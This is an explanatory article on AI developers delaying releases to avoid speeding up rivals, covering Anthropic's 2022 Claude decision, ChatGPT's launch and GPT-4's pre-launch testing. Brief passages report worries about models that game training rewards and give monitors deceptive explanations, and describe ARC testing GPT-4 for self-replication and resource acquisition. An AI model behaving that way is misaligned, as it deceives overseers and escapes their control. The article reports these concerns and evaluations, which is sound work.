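# Delaying or withholding AI releases to avoid accelerating competition

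## How releasing a model can speed up competitors

Releasing an AI model that is better than any the public has seen may lead competitors to move faster, and some developers have given this as a reason to wait. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022 partly for this reason, and OpenAI gave the same concern as one reason for the six months of safety work before it launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release intensifies racing between developers, leading to lower safety standards, bad norms and an earlier arrival of advanced AI.

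A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it. The company can release it as a product such as a chatbot, through an interface that programmers call from their own software (an API), or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, including for AI research. It can go on for months before a release, or with no release planned. The frontier is the set of most capable models in existence at a given time. The public frontier includes only released models, so a company can be well ahead of it without outsiders knowing.

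### Five channels from a release to a rival

The easiest thing for a rival to learn from a release is that a capability is achievable. A laboratory choosing among several expensive research bets can drop most of them once a competitor has shown which one works. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI made public in 2020, is a well-studied example. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, written in late 2022 for the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. According to the summary of the same study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the two seemed to have been held back because they hadn't realized how useful such models are and how predictably the benefits grow with size.

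That estimate is uncertain because it concerns what would have happened if OpenAI had decided otherwise, and because it is based only on the trend in computing power used for training and the recollections of a few researchers. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months ahead of that trend. One researcher thought other laboratories had moved in GPT-3's direction about a year sooner because of it. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the push came from insider knowledge, the paper, or the excitement that followed.

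The excitement matters because it attracts money and people. Attention to GPT-3 surged only when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, after the paper had been published. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) explains that investors and managers respond because performance improves predictably with scale, which lets an institution estimate what a given sum will buy and makes a large training run look less risky. A prominent model also helps its owner recruit scarce researchers. About a year after GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, the United States and Britain announced a burst of similar-sized models. The timing is consistent with imitation, though Irving's remark suggests that at least one of those projects had origins before GPT-3.

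Some releases could instead make it harder for weaker rivals to raise money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the January 2025 release of R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights and very low prices, as a macro-financial event, and treats such releases as news about what frontier AI costs to produce. The paper suggests that the firms most exposed to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, may be other laboratories that sell near-frontier models and lack the complementary assets of the large American incumbents.

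A release also takes customers from rivals, or threatens to, which gives them a reason to launch unfinished products early. This is the core of race dynamics, in which competitors press each other to develop or release sooner, and with less care, than each would choose alone. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, describes OpenAI's competitors as building rival models as fast as they could after ChatGPT. One of those experts, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, said the large companies feared a winner-take-all contest. Pressure to ship may not advance the underlying technology much, since its first effect is to shorten the time a company spends testing a model before release.

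Technical knowledge spreads through papers, code and conversation, often around the time a model is released, but sharing it is a separate decision. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but not the software it had used for training. Researchers working on Megatron-LM, training code from the chip maker Nvidia, had to fill this gap, which took time. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the BLOOM project then used the code to build models of GPT-3's size. Cottier coined the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which the spread of tools and partial results speeds the spread of the model itself. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, he adds that researchers at the leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish details of their training methods.

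It is unclear how much such know-how helps developers at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to growth in training compute, and only modestly to shared algorithms or any one developer's techniques. Efficiency gains matter more below the frontier, but some of the knowledge behind them stays proprietary, so it may spread more slowly than people often assume. If this is right, a release speeds up a leading rival more by making investors willing to give it more money than by teaching its engineers anything.

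The last way a release can help competitors is through distillation, which is possible only if outsiders can query the model. Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. This is Anthropic's own account, which also supports its existing case for export controls, and it does not show how much the exchanges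 improved anyone's model.

All five channels operate within a limited catch-up time, which is the time between one developer having or announcing a model and another offering a comparable one. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion whose participants thought a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) puts the gap between GPT-3's announcement and DeepMind's development of Gopher, a comparable model, at about seven months, although DeepMind announced Gopher considerably later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12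 months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer delays a release for longer than its lead, a rival will probably release something similar first.

### What each form of restraint closes

Delay means releasing a finished or nearly finished model later than the developer could have. Withholding means keeping it from the public with no release date set. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions or admits small groups of users before the full release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A restricted release gives the model only to selected organisations. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) reports a variant under consideration in which a developer would offer its most advanced systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications and keep their full capabilities from the public. A developer can also launch a model with little publicity, or release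 it without publishing anything about its methods.

The table sets these against the channels. Its entries follow from the mechanisms just described; nobody has measured them.

| Form of restraint | Proof it can be done | Money and talent | Pressure to ship | Technical knowledge | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Postponed, if secret | Postponed, if secret | Mostly postponed | Postponed, unless a paper comes first | Postponed |
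| Withholding | Closed only if secret | Closed only if secret | Mostly closed | Closed, if methods stay private | Closed |
| Staged release | Open | Open | Weaker at first | Depends on what the developer publishes | Limited to the versions and users admitted |
| Restricted release | Open | Open | Weaker | Mostly closed | Narrowed to approved users |
| Quiet launch | Slower | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged | Open |
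| Methods unpublished | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Open |

The first two columns depend on secrecy, which is hard to keep. Cottier notes that a press article in early 2020 seems to have referred to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to preliminary work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. In November 2026, Mills (2026) wrote about models that neither company had shipped in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays from the article that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A rival that reads this learns what to aim for, as do its investors, even though it cannot distil the model or copy its training code. A quiet launch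 has a similar weakness, since users who find something striking will publicize it themselves.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publication.

Full secrecy also has drawbacks. With GPT-2, OpenAI could not learn how far other laboratories had got in replicating the model, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) concludes that keeping results private hinders coordination over release. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that sharing information about what existing systems can and cannot do significantly lowers the risk from powerful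 AI, even though it may draw more investment into the field. A related objection is that restraint creates an overhang, a gap between what developers could release and what they have released, which may later close suddenly.

### Why developers hold models back

A developer may delay or withhold a model for at least five reasons, one of which is fear of accelerating rivals. It may also fear misuse, for example by hackers or propagandists. It may distrust the model's behaviour. The employees in the Axios report, for example, worried about systems that game their training rewards and give their human monitors deceptive explanations. The product may be unfinished, or the developer may want to keep trade secrets.

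A developer might withhold a model to prevent misuse or to avoid accelerating competition. Better filters against misuse would remove the first motive but not the second. Only the second depends on what rivals have already released, so a developer concerned only about acceleration should be willing to release its model once another developer has released one as good.

Public statements rarely show how much each motive contributed to a delay, because a company can have several and has no need to say how it weighed them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in one clause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, described the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a broader push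 in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. Even an apparently specific reason can be ambiguous. Amodei's essay attributed a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model mainly to alignment and to security around its weights, but protecting weights from theft keeps them from both criminals and competitors.

According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already disclosed that delay to investors in the risk factors of its October 2026 stock-market filing, which warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Investors therefore read about the delay as a commercial risk before the public read about it as a safety measure, though both descriptions can be true.

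### The incentive to ship anyway

Suppose two developers, A and B, have comparable models ready, and each would prefer both waiting to both rushing. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters, with higher being better.

| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A ships | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by releasing whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A senior member of OpenAI described this pressure in an interview that Cottier quotes. The company had held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and the interviewee said the wait was nerve-racking because it would have been very damaging if another group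 had published first.

The table assumes that B has a model ready to ship. If B is a year behind, A can wait some months at little risk, and its decision depends mainly on whether releasing would help B catch up sooner, which a one-round table cannot show. The table also assumes that each developer prefers shipping alone to joint restraint. If the payoff for shipping alone drops from 4 to 2, for a developer that takes the dangers of a race seriously, that developer does best by doing whatever its rival does, so it has reason to wait only if it trusts the rival to wait too.

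Trust is difficult to earn when promises are easy to make. A costly signal, an act that shows intent credibly because the actor gives something up, might help if rivals can see what was given up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei described Anthropic's 2026 setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". *Same Song, New Ticker* replied that nobody outside the company could confirm that the training date had moved, because they had not seen the original date.

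OpenAI had proposed a way out of the dilemma in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met the description, and it also wrote in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence the outcome. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later restated the clause as a promise to help other organisations advance safety instead of racing them, again only in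 late-stage development. Neither version covers an ordinary product launch years before AGI, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide about in 2022.

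## Anthropic keeps Claude private in 2022 and OpenAI launches ChatGPT

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021. By the summer of 2022, about 50 people worked there, and they had trained a chatbot named Claude. Amodei thought it was far more powerful than anything he had seen before, but Anthropic kept it private. OpenAI launched a similar chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

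### When Anthropic had a working Claude

Accounts of when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude differ by several months. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it did so in the spring of 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company had just finished the training in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. That would be late August or early September.

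Both dates may be right. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Anthropic could have had an early version in the spring and a finished chatbot by late summer. This is a guess, since neither account separates the two stages. Anthropic gave its date less than a year after the events, while Perrigo relied on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees about two years later. But Perrigo was describing the moment when Amodei had to choose whether to release the model, so his date is probably the better one for that decision.

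Ben Mann, another co-founder, has recalled that before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic shared a version of Claude with friends and family through Slack, a workplace chat program. So people outside the company had used Claude, and could talk about it, while Anthropic was keeping it from the public.

Anthropic's apparent lead depends on when Claude was ready. If it was ready in May 2022, Anthropic had it six months before ChatGPT launched and withheld it for about ten months. If it was ready at the end of August, Anthropic had it three months before ChatGPT and withheld it for a little over six. In either case, Anthropic was ahead only of publicly released models. OpenAI had been building its own chatbot since early 2022 and also had GPT-4, a much stronger model that it had not yet released.

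### The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic has not published any explanation written in 2022 of why it kept Claude private. The closest to a statement from the time is a short passage in *Core views*, written at least six months after the decision and a few days before Claude's public launch. *Core views* says that Anthropic chose to prioritise using Claude for safety research over deploying it publicly, and that it had since begun to deploy the model because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

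The passage directly follows Anthropic's explanation that it keeps its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress. Earlier in the essay, the company warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems, and that research done for safety must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. The passage does not mention a race, and Anthropic did not explicitly connect these points to Claude, but the connection is easy to infer.

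The essay argues that many serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to frontier models. That need explains why Anthropic wanted a powerful model better than it explains why the company did not sell it, since a company can study and sell a model at the same time, as Anthropic has done ever since. Anthropic's condition for release is better evidence of its motive. The company tied release to what other companies had already made public, which a developer has little reason to do unless it is worried about advancing the public frontier itself.

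The later accounts are all recollections. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous AI systems, and that Anthropic had continued internal safety testing instead of launching. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but he added that it was "not totally clear-cut". Mann said a launch would have caused too much acceleration, using the term much as OpenAI did in 2023.

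In February 2026 Amodei gave a fuller version on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. As NDTV reported it, he said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone in knowing what a chatbot of this kind could do. His remark is consistent with a worry that a release would put pressure on other companies to release their own, since companies that already understand the technology may still hesitate to offer it to the public until another company does.

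The language has become more dramatic over time, from a "gap" in 2023 to a "race" in 2024 and an "arms race" in 2026. Hindsight probably accounts for some of this, since talk of a race was common in the industry by 2024 and a founder looking back would naturally describe his earlier worry in the same terms. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, because choosing not to release looks better than missing one of the most successful consumer launches in the history of software. However, *Core views* mentions the decision in only two sentences, within a description of research categories, where a company would be unlikely to boast.

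The 2023 statement therefore supports a fairly modest claim, that Anthropic did not want to advance the public frontier and preferred to use Claude for research. The stronger claim, that it foresaw an industry-wide race and stayed out to prevent one, depends on the memories of two founders. Their accounts are consistent with each other and with the earlier statement, but both men have a stake in how people see the decision.

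Amodei also compared his choice to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a developer that waits while its rival releases does worst, so the comparison explains the temptation to release better than it explains Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic seems to have assumed in 2022 that its rivals were unlikely to release soon, or would release only in response, and it was only partly right.

### Whether a company of 50 people could have launched

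A simpler explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power or the product staff to launch anything. The contrast with OpenAI makes this plausible. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, put OpenAI's staff at around 300. Internal documents seen by his magazine, Fortune, projected spending of $416 million on computing and data in 2022, against revenue of just under $30 million. Microsoft had also built clusters of specialised machines for OpenAI to train and run its models on. Anthropic had about a sixth of OpenAI's staff and had never sold a product.

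Launching a chatbot with 100,000 daily users might have cost roughly $1.5 million a month in computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that each ChatGPT interaction cost "single-digit cents" in computing. If each interaction cost five cents and each user had ten a day, the total would be $50,000 a day.

Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an account of a betting pool in which OpenAI employees guessed how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Anthropic could have paid for a service of that size, since, according to Perrigo, the cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in the company.

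FTX's investment in Anthropic could not have supported a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT for long. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to a New York Times report cited by Willison (2023). At ten interactions per visit and five cents per interaction, that much use would cost $2.5 million a day, or $75 million a month, and would have used up FTX's whole investment in less than seven months. These assumptions are crude, and Anthropic's computing prices would have been different, but the gap between $1.5 million and $75 million is large enough that even sizable errors would not close it.

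A shortage of money and machines would explain why Anthropic didn't launch to the mass market, but it doesn't explain well why there was no launch at all, since the company could have used a waiting list or sold access to a handful of companies. Mann's recollection of the Slack version suggests that the model already worked well enough for outsiders to use. Anthropic may have lacked staff to filter harmful answers and deal with abuse more than it lacked money or machines. In that case, having too few staff and wanting more time to make the system safe would be almost the same reason for waiting.

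The timing of the eventual launch does not show which explanation is right either. Anthropic would have launched soon after ChatGPT if it had been waiting for a rival to go first, but it might also have launched around then if it had been waiting for money and staff, because ChatGPT brought a rush of investment into the field within weeks. Anthropic's word "prioritise" suggests that resources played some part, since a company with plenty of people and computing power has less need to set priorities. The condition about the public state of the art is harder to explain by resources alone. Both probably mattered, and a budget or staffing plan from the summer of 2022 would be better evidence of how much each did than another interview.

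### How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT

A team at OpenAI started building a chatbot in early 2022 to make the company's models better at producing exactly what users wanted, not to create a mass-market product. According to Kahn, OpenAI had found this hard with GPT-3, and the team proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A chatbot suited this method because people's replies would constantly show where it had gone right or wrong.

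The first testers were unimpressed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its co-founders, told Kahn that people were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked suitable data to train them. Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* quotes Brockman's remark to Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". OpenAI had set the general chatbot aside around the time that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was becoming popular after its release in August 2022.

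In November 2022 OpenAI changed its mind and launched ChatGPT. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC that executives had spent an entire meeting a few weeks earlier discussing whether to release the chatbot, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. He said people were unsure whether releasing it was the right thing to do, or even worth their time.

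The team that built the chatbot also had doubts. In a history for the launch's second anniversary, Techyes (2024) describes a debate about narrowing the chatbot to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, another co-founder, argued for keeping it general. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development with features such as web browsing. Others had just watched Meta take down Galactica, a language model for scientists, after it generated false research. Galactica's failure showed that launching too early could embarrass a company, but OpenAI released its chatbot only weeks later.

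OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and launched it so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice. Brockman told Kahn the decision was close to a last resort. About a million people tried the chatbot within five days.

According to these on-the-record accounts, OpenAI had run out of better ideas for its chatbot and decided to see what the public made of it. None of them gives fear of rivals as the main reason for the launch. OpenAI's executives and staff worried about embarrassment and whether the product was good enough, but nobody has recalled an argument over whether a launch would make other companies move faster, the question that had occupied Amodei a few months earlier.

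### Whether word of Claude hastened the launch

Other reports give competition a larger role. In his February 2023 summary of the New York Times report, Willison wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, but he named no particular rival. Forbes, in a passage that Willison later quoted, reported that OpenAI changed course in November because the specialised alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and because tools such as Stable Diffusion had set off an explosion of activity in AI.

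In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that rumours had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders told staff in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. They cited three people who were at the company at the time for that instruction, but gave no separate source for the rumours and did not quote anyone saying that the rumours were the reason. Hao returned to the episode in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

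The best documentary evidence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company's board in 2018. It includes an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, which Willison reproduces. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

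The email shows that, two months before ChatGPT, Altman was considering what rivals might do first when he thought about the timing of a release. It is about a different model and does not mention Anthropic or a chatbot. Altman and Amodei both thought a release would change how competitors behaved, but Amodei expected it to spur them on, while Altman expected it to discourage them.

| Claim | Basis | Grade |
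|---|---|---|
| Altman wanted to release a small model before Stability AI did | His email to the board, October 2022 | Documented |
| Executives doubted whether to launch ChatGPT at all | Lightcap's interview with CNBC | Documented, by a participant's later account |
| OpenAI dropped the general chatbot and then revived it | Brockman's interviews with Kahn and Forbes | Documented, by a participant's later account |
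| OpenAI feared that a rival would upstage it | New York Times report, February 2023 | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot circulated at OpenAI | Hao and Warzel | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Those rumours brought the launch forward | The order of events in Hao and Warzel's account | Guessed |
| OpenAI timed the launch to help it raise money | A cynic's view that Kahn mentions and OpenAI denies | Guessed |

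The guess about Claude is reasonable. Fourteen of Anthropic's early staff had come from OpenAI, so people at the two companies had many acquaintances in common, some of whom may have been among the friends who tried Claude in Slack. A rumour about Anthropic would also have mattered more to OpenAI than one about an unfamiliar company, given how Anthropic's founders had left. But executives who were nervous about rivals in general had other companies to worry about, and Stability is the one Altman named in writing.

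If the guess is right, Anthropic unintentionally gave OpenAI both a reason to hurry and a chance to launch first, because outsiders had heard about Claude but could not buy it. Anthropic could have avoided this only by keeping the project secret from people who knew its staff well, or by telling OpenAI that it had no launch planned. There is no public evidence that the companies discussed Anthropic's plans. OpenAI had been developing chatbots all year and expected to launch GPT-4 in 2023, so the rumour would explain only why it did not wait for that model.

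### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

The New York Times reported alarm at Google on 21 December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to the blog Neuron Makers. Kahn wrote in January that Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red". Google's concern was commercial, because people could now put their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. Google had more than 90% of the internet search market, and search brought in about 60% of its revenue.

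Microsoft had a matching opportunity because its search engine, Bing, had only about 3% of the market. In late January 2023 it announced a further investment in OpenAI of as much as $10 billion. Google presented its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, before the public could use it, and Microsoft showed a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology the next day. By 8 February, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere* (2023), Microsoft was also building the technology into its Office software. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and main investor, the new Bing served more to compete with Google than to compete with ChatGPT.

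Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, said in early February that it would soon finish testing a chatbot called Ernie, and presented it on 16 March. *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* (Gordon, 2023) had already described ChatGPT in January as part of a contest between the United States and China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, so Baidu was not losing users to it at home. But the publicity around ChatGPT reached China, as did the proof that the public would take to such a product.

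Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, the same month OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and on 10 May it opened Bard in about 180 countries. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, the largest search companies in the United States and China had each announced or released a chatbot.

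Some of this would have happened anyway. Google had worked on conversational models for years, and building a chatbot from nothing takes longer than ten weeks, so ChatGPT cannot have started these projects. It probably changed when the companies released them to the public. An article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation, also concludes that ChatGPT's release probably pushed others to deploy. In it, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved or what people might misuse them for.

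Investors moved as quickly as the search companies. Kahn described venture capital firms competing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees in a sale that valued the company at a reported $29 billion. OpenAI forecast in its documents that its revenue would grow from under $30 million in 2022 to $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024. Companies deciding whether to fund a chatbot could now point to a customer base, which had not existed when Amodei decided to keep Claude private.

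ChatGPT's launch raises a problem for Anthropic's test of whether a release is safe. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, an improved version of models that programmers could already reach through its API, so the launch added fairly little to the public state of the art. But now anyone could use the model for free, in plain conversation. If a launch can set off this much activity without a large advance in capability, comparing a model's capability with that of the best public one misses part of the risk. Amodei's worry in 2022 also looks more reasonable, since a free Claude that summer might have had the same effect regardless of its technical lead.

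### Why Anthropic then released Claude

ChatGPT removed Anthropic's main reason to wait. According to NDTV, Amodei said on Kamath's podcast that another company had launched and the arms race had begun, so Anthropic could release its own model. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months but had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. *Core views* gives a narrower explanation for the same decision, referring only to a smaller gap.

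By Anthropic's account, it did not wait for the gap to close completely. A "smaller" gap implies that Claude was still somewhat ahead of what the public could use on 8 March 2023. If so, the lead lasted less than a week after that, because Anthropic launched Claude and OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March.

Anthropic also had positive reasons to release Claude. *Core views* argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also wanted to learn to put new safety research into real products quickly, which it could not do without products. Money mattered too, though the essay does not give it as a reason for the launch. Frontier models were becoming more expensive with each generation, and FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022, so Anthropic needed other investors and, before long, customers.

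These reasons would also apply to almost any later model, so critics have doubted that we can learn much about the company from its restraint in 2022. Some of the critics Perrigo describes argue that Anthropic adds to dangerous competitive pressure simply by building frontier models, whenever it releases them. Amodei answered that nobody can find out how dangerous such systems are without building and studying them. That is a reason to train Claude, but it doesn't settle how soon Anthropic had to sell it.

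Neither explanation accounts for the interval between the two launches. A developer worried only about starting a race could have released its model in the first week of December 2022, when ChatGPT already had a million users. Anthropic took another three and a half months to release Claude. Further safety testing would explain the interval, as would the ordinary work of turning a research model into a product a small company could sell and support.

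## OpenAI holds GPT-4 and asks forecasters about acceleration

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months, the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, prepared GPT-4 for release, and recruited forecasters to predict how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. The forecasters expected a further six-month delay to reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that delay and did not explain why.

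### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before the launch

When OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4 had "finished training", it probably meant only pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The company kept fine-tuning the model for months afterwards so that it would follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But the model already had most of its ability after pre-training. The pre-trained and fine-tuned versions did equally well on average when OpenAI tested them on multiple-choice exam questions.

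In August, OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to look for ways the model could cause harm, a practice known as red-teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. One of them connected an early version of GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and other tools, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same method might also find alternatives to a dangerous compound. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

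OpenAI used the testers' findings to train the model further. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Some of the new training data came from false answers that ChatGPT users had flagged, so releasing ChatGPT helped OpenAI prepare GPT-4 for launch. The technical report also credits staff for work that had little to do with safety, including pricing, launch partners, the website and the systems that run the model for customers.

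At launch, OpenAI said it had spent eight months on the safety work, according to a reader who copied out the passage. The later version of the card gives six months, with a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, began sooner. OpenAI seems to have added this footnote after launch, because the next note was number 25 in the copied text and is now number 26. The company made other changes to the card too, including adding thanks to an engineer for spotting a flaw involving DALL-E 3, an image generator released months after GPT-4.

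Neither figure quite matches the dates, because OpenAI had been working on its launch plan since early August, a little over seven months before 14 March. The launch announcement also gave six months, so OpenAI may have changed the card to match it.

Neither figure shows how long OpenAI waited because of concern about acceleration, which it called only "one of the reasons" for the time it spent. That concern added nothing to the delay if testing and fine-tuning needed every week until March, but it might account for as much as three months if GPT-4 could have been released safely in December.

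OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March, four days before its public release. If the company had been holding back a finished product, it would probably have completed those tests weeks earlier. The timing suggests that OpenAI was hurrying to get ready more than waiting for the right moment, but this is weak evidence because it had already tested several similar versions.

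OpenAI also did not wait for every safety test before releasing GPT-4. ARC never had access to the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that limited earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version to reliably judge its most dangerous abilities.

### What acceleration risk means

Section 2.12 of OpenAI's GPT-4 system card lists three harms under acceleration risk: lower safety standards, bad norms and shorter timelines to advanced AI. These can occur separately. A launch could push a rival to release an existing model with less testing, which would lower standards without speeding up new capabilities. It could also shorten timelines by drawing billions of dollars into the field, even if every company kept testing as carefully as before. Timelines are the easiest of the three to measure, because one can record when a rival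 releases a comparable model. The weeks a company spends on testing would be a rough measure of standards. Norms are harder to measure, partly because people disagree about which ones are bad. For example, OpenAI's refusal to describe how it trained GPT-4 might slow rivals down, but many researchers consider such secrecy a bad norm.

As background, OpenAI cited *Racing to the precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model an AI race mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team slightly behind its rival can overtake it by lowering *s*, which gives the rival a reason to lower its own.

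The danger in this model increases with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also tends to increase as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and a launch shows every rival roughly how far ahead the leader is. A team with a large enough lead can take every precaution and still win, but a small lead that everyone knows about pushes teams to cut corners. A developer that believes in this model should worry most about launching when its rivals are close behind.

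### How the forecasting exercise worked

OpenAI recruited what it called expert forecasters, judging their expertise by their track record in forecasting competitions. It cited *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about people who predict world events unusually well. OpenAI did not say that the forecasters had any particular knowledge of AI.

The forecasters considered changes to the launch plan, such as a different date, communications strategy or way of selling the model. They then predicted how each change might affect indicators of acceleration risk that people could check later, such as whether a named company had released a certain kind of product by a certain date. Without such indicators, a prediction like "less racing" would be too vague to prove wrong.

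The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and launching it with less publicity than GPT-3 had received. The forecasters also considered different ways of selling the model, but OpenAI published nothing about how these would compare.

| Part of the exercise | What OpenAI published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
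| Forecasters | They had good records in competitions | Their number, their names, and what they knew about GPT-4 |
| Launch plans | Timing, communications and commercialisation varied | The exact alternatives, apart from the two it named |
| Indicators | They were concrete | What they were and when they would resolve |
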